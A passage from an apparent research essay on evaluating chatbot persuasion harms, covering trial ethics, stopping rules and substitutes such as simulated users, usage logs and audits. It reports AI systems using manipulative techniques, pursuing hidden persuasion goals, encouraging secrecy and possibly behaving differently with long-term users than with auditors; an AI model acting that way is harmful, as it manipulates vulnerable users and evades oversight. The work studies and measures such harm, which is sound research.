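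Researchers can be fairly open about what they are doing. Velez and colleagues told people before they joined that they might encounter persuasive information, and a longer trial could do the same without naming the topic. The warning might make people more guarded than they would be with an ordinary chatbot, which is another reason to treat a small effect with caution.

Excluding vulnerable people from a trial protects them but can hide the harm the trial is meant to find. Suppose 5% of users are vulnerable, 4% of those would be seriously harmed, and nobody else would. Among 10,000 unscreened users, 20 would be seriously harmed. A trial that screened out every vulnerable person would find no cases, however many people it recruited.

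Researchers should still keep people at high risk out of the persuasive groups. Assigning someone with a history of psychosis to an AI instructed to change their beliefs would be indefensible. With clinical support, researchers could study people at risk more safely. For example, they could randomly offer some of them help cutting down their use, or a chatbot that flatters them less, and see whether they do better than those who continue as before. Researchers should also report how many people they excluded from the main trial, and why.

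Researchers usually debrief participants right after the last question, because explaining the study any earlier would disturb the beliefs they are measuring. In this trial, that means some participants would wait eight months for a debriefing. The delay is easier to defend if the claim is harmless and participants agreed to encounter persuasion, but researchers would still owe them the arguments they hadn't heard.

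Researchers should also check that the debriefing works. Akbulut and colleagues required participants to pass a quiz on their debriefing. Passing shows that people understood it, but not that the original claim had stopped influencing them. Another survey a month after the debriefing would show whether the AI's influence had ended.

The trial also needs rules for stopping. Velez and colleagues used software that alerted them to sensitive or unsafe conversations so they could respond. In a longer study, staff should suspend access to the AI for anyone who loses sleep, stops taking medication or breaks off contact with a relative because of the conversations, and should help that person get support. Losing the AI can itself be distressing, so people in the groups whose access is withdrawn should know in advance that they might lose it and have someone to call.

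An independent board should monitor the totals and decide when to end the whole trial. The repeated and neutral groups are the same size, so if persuasion made no difference, each serious case would be equally likely to occur in either. In that case, the chance that the first five would all occur in the repeated groups is 1 in 32 (0.5⁵). A board might reasonably stop there, or sooner if the cases were severe. Stopping early would prevent researchers from learning how much worse the harm would have become, but no result would justify letting it continue.

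### Cheaper substitutes

A trial like this would take most of a year, and developers often release several models in that time. They will want faster tests, even if those answer only part of the question.

Testing with simulated users is the fastest method. One AI plays the user while another tries to persuade it, so researchers can run thousands of conversations without risk to anyone. This is a reasonable way to find out what a model does, such as whether it encourages secrecy, but simulated users don't behave quite like people. Akbulut and colleagues found that the AI used manipulative techniques more often with simulated users than with real ones.

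Simulations are less useful for predicting the effect on people. *The Hidden Puppet Master* tested how well AI models could read real conversations and predict how far each person's belief had moved. The predictions correlated with the actual changes at about 0.3 to 0.5, so they accounted for only 9% to 25% of the variation (the square of the correlation). Some models consistently predicted too much change and others too little. The models were also predicting beliefs right after a chat. To find out whether a simulated user can predict a belief six months later, researchers would first need six months of data from real people.

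Counting the manipulative techniques in an AI's messages doesn't reliably show how much those messages change beliefs. In the policy conversations studied by Akbulut and colleagues, such techniques appeared in 30.3% of the AI's messages when it was told to use them, and in 8.8% when it had only a hidden goal, yet the two versions were about equally persuasive. Appeals to fear and guilt were even associated with less belief change. In chronic fraud, a count could also miss the fraudster's daily messages about the weather or a sick relative, which contain no obvious manipulation but build the trust that later makes a request for money work.

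Usage logs come from real people, cover months or years, and are large enough to include rare cases. They can show that someone has gone from ten minutes a day to ten hours, or has started asking how to keep something from their family, but not what that person believes after closing the app or how they would have fared without it. Logs are better for measuring exposure, and Velez and colleagues argue that future evaluations should measure how often persuasive content reaches people in ordinary use.

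Velez and colleagues also suggest that independent auditors could give chatbots the same prompts over time and check whether the answers become more politicised. This could reveal a hidden instruction that applied to all users. It could easily miss a chatbot that behaves differently with someone who has talked to it every day for a year, because the auditor would have no such history with it.

Natural experiments can provide better evidence of cause and effect. They use a change the researchers didn't arrange, such as an outage or a feature that reaches one country before another. An outage of a few hours would show how many people rush to another chatbot, but it is too short to show whether a belief fades. A staggered release could show more if the users who got the feature first were otherwise similar to those who got it later.

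Companies could make that comparison much more reliable by choosing at random who gets a new feature first. If they kept the groups separate and surveyed both six months later, they would have a randomised trial of a feature such as longer memory or a warmer personality, potentially with enough people to detect rare harm. Users would have to agree to take part, and companies would need to follow up carefully with those who didn't answer, since someone who has withdrawn from friends and family may also ignore a survey.
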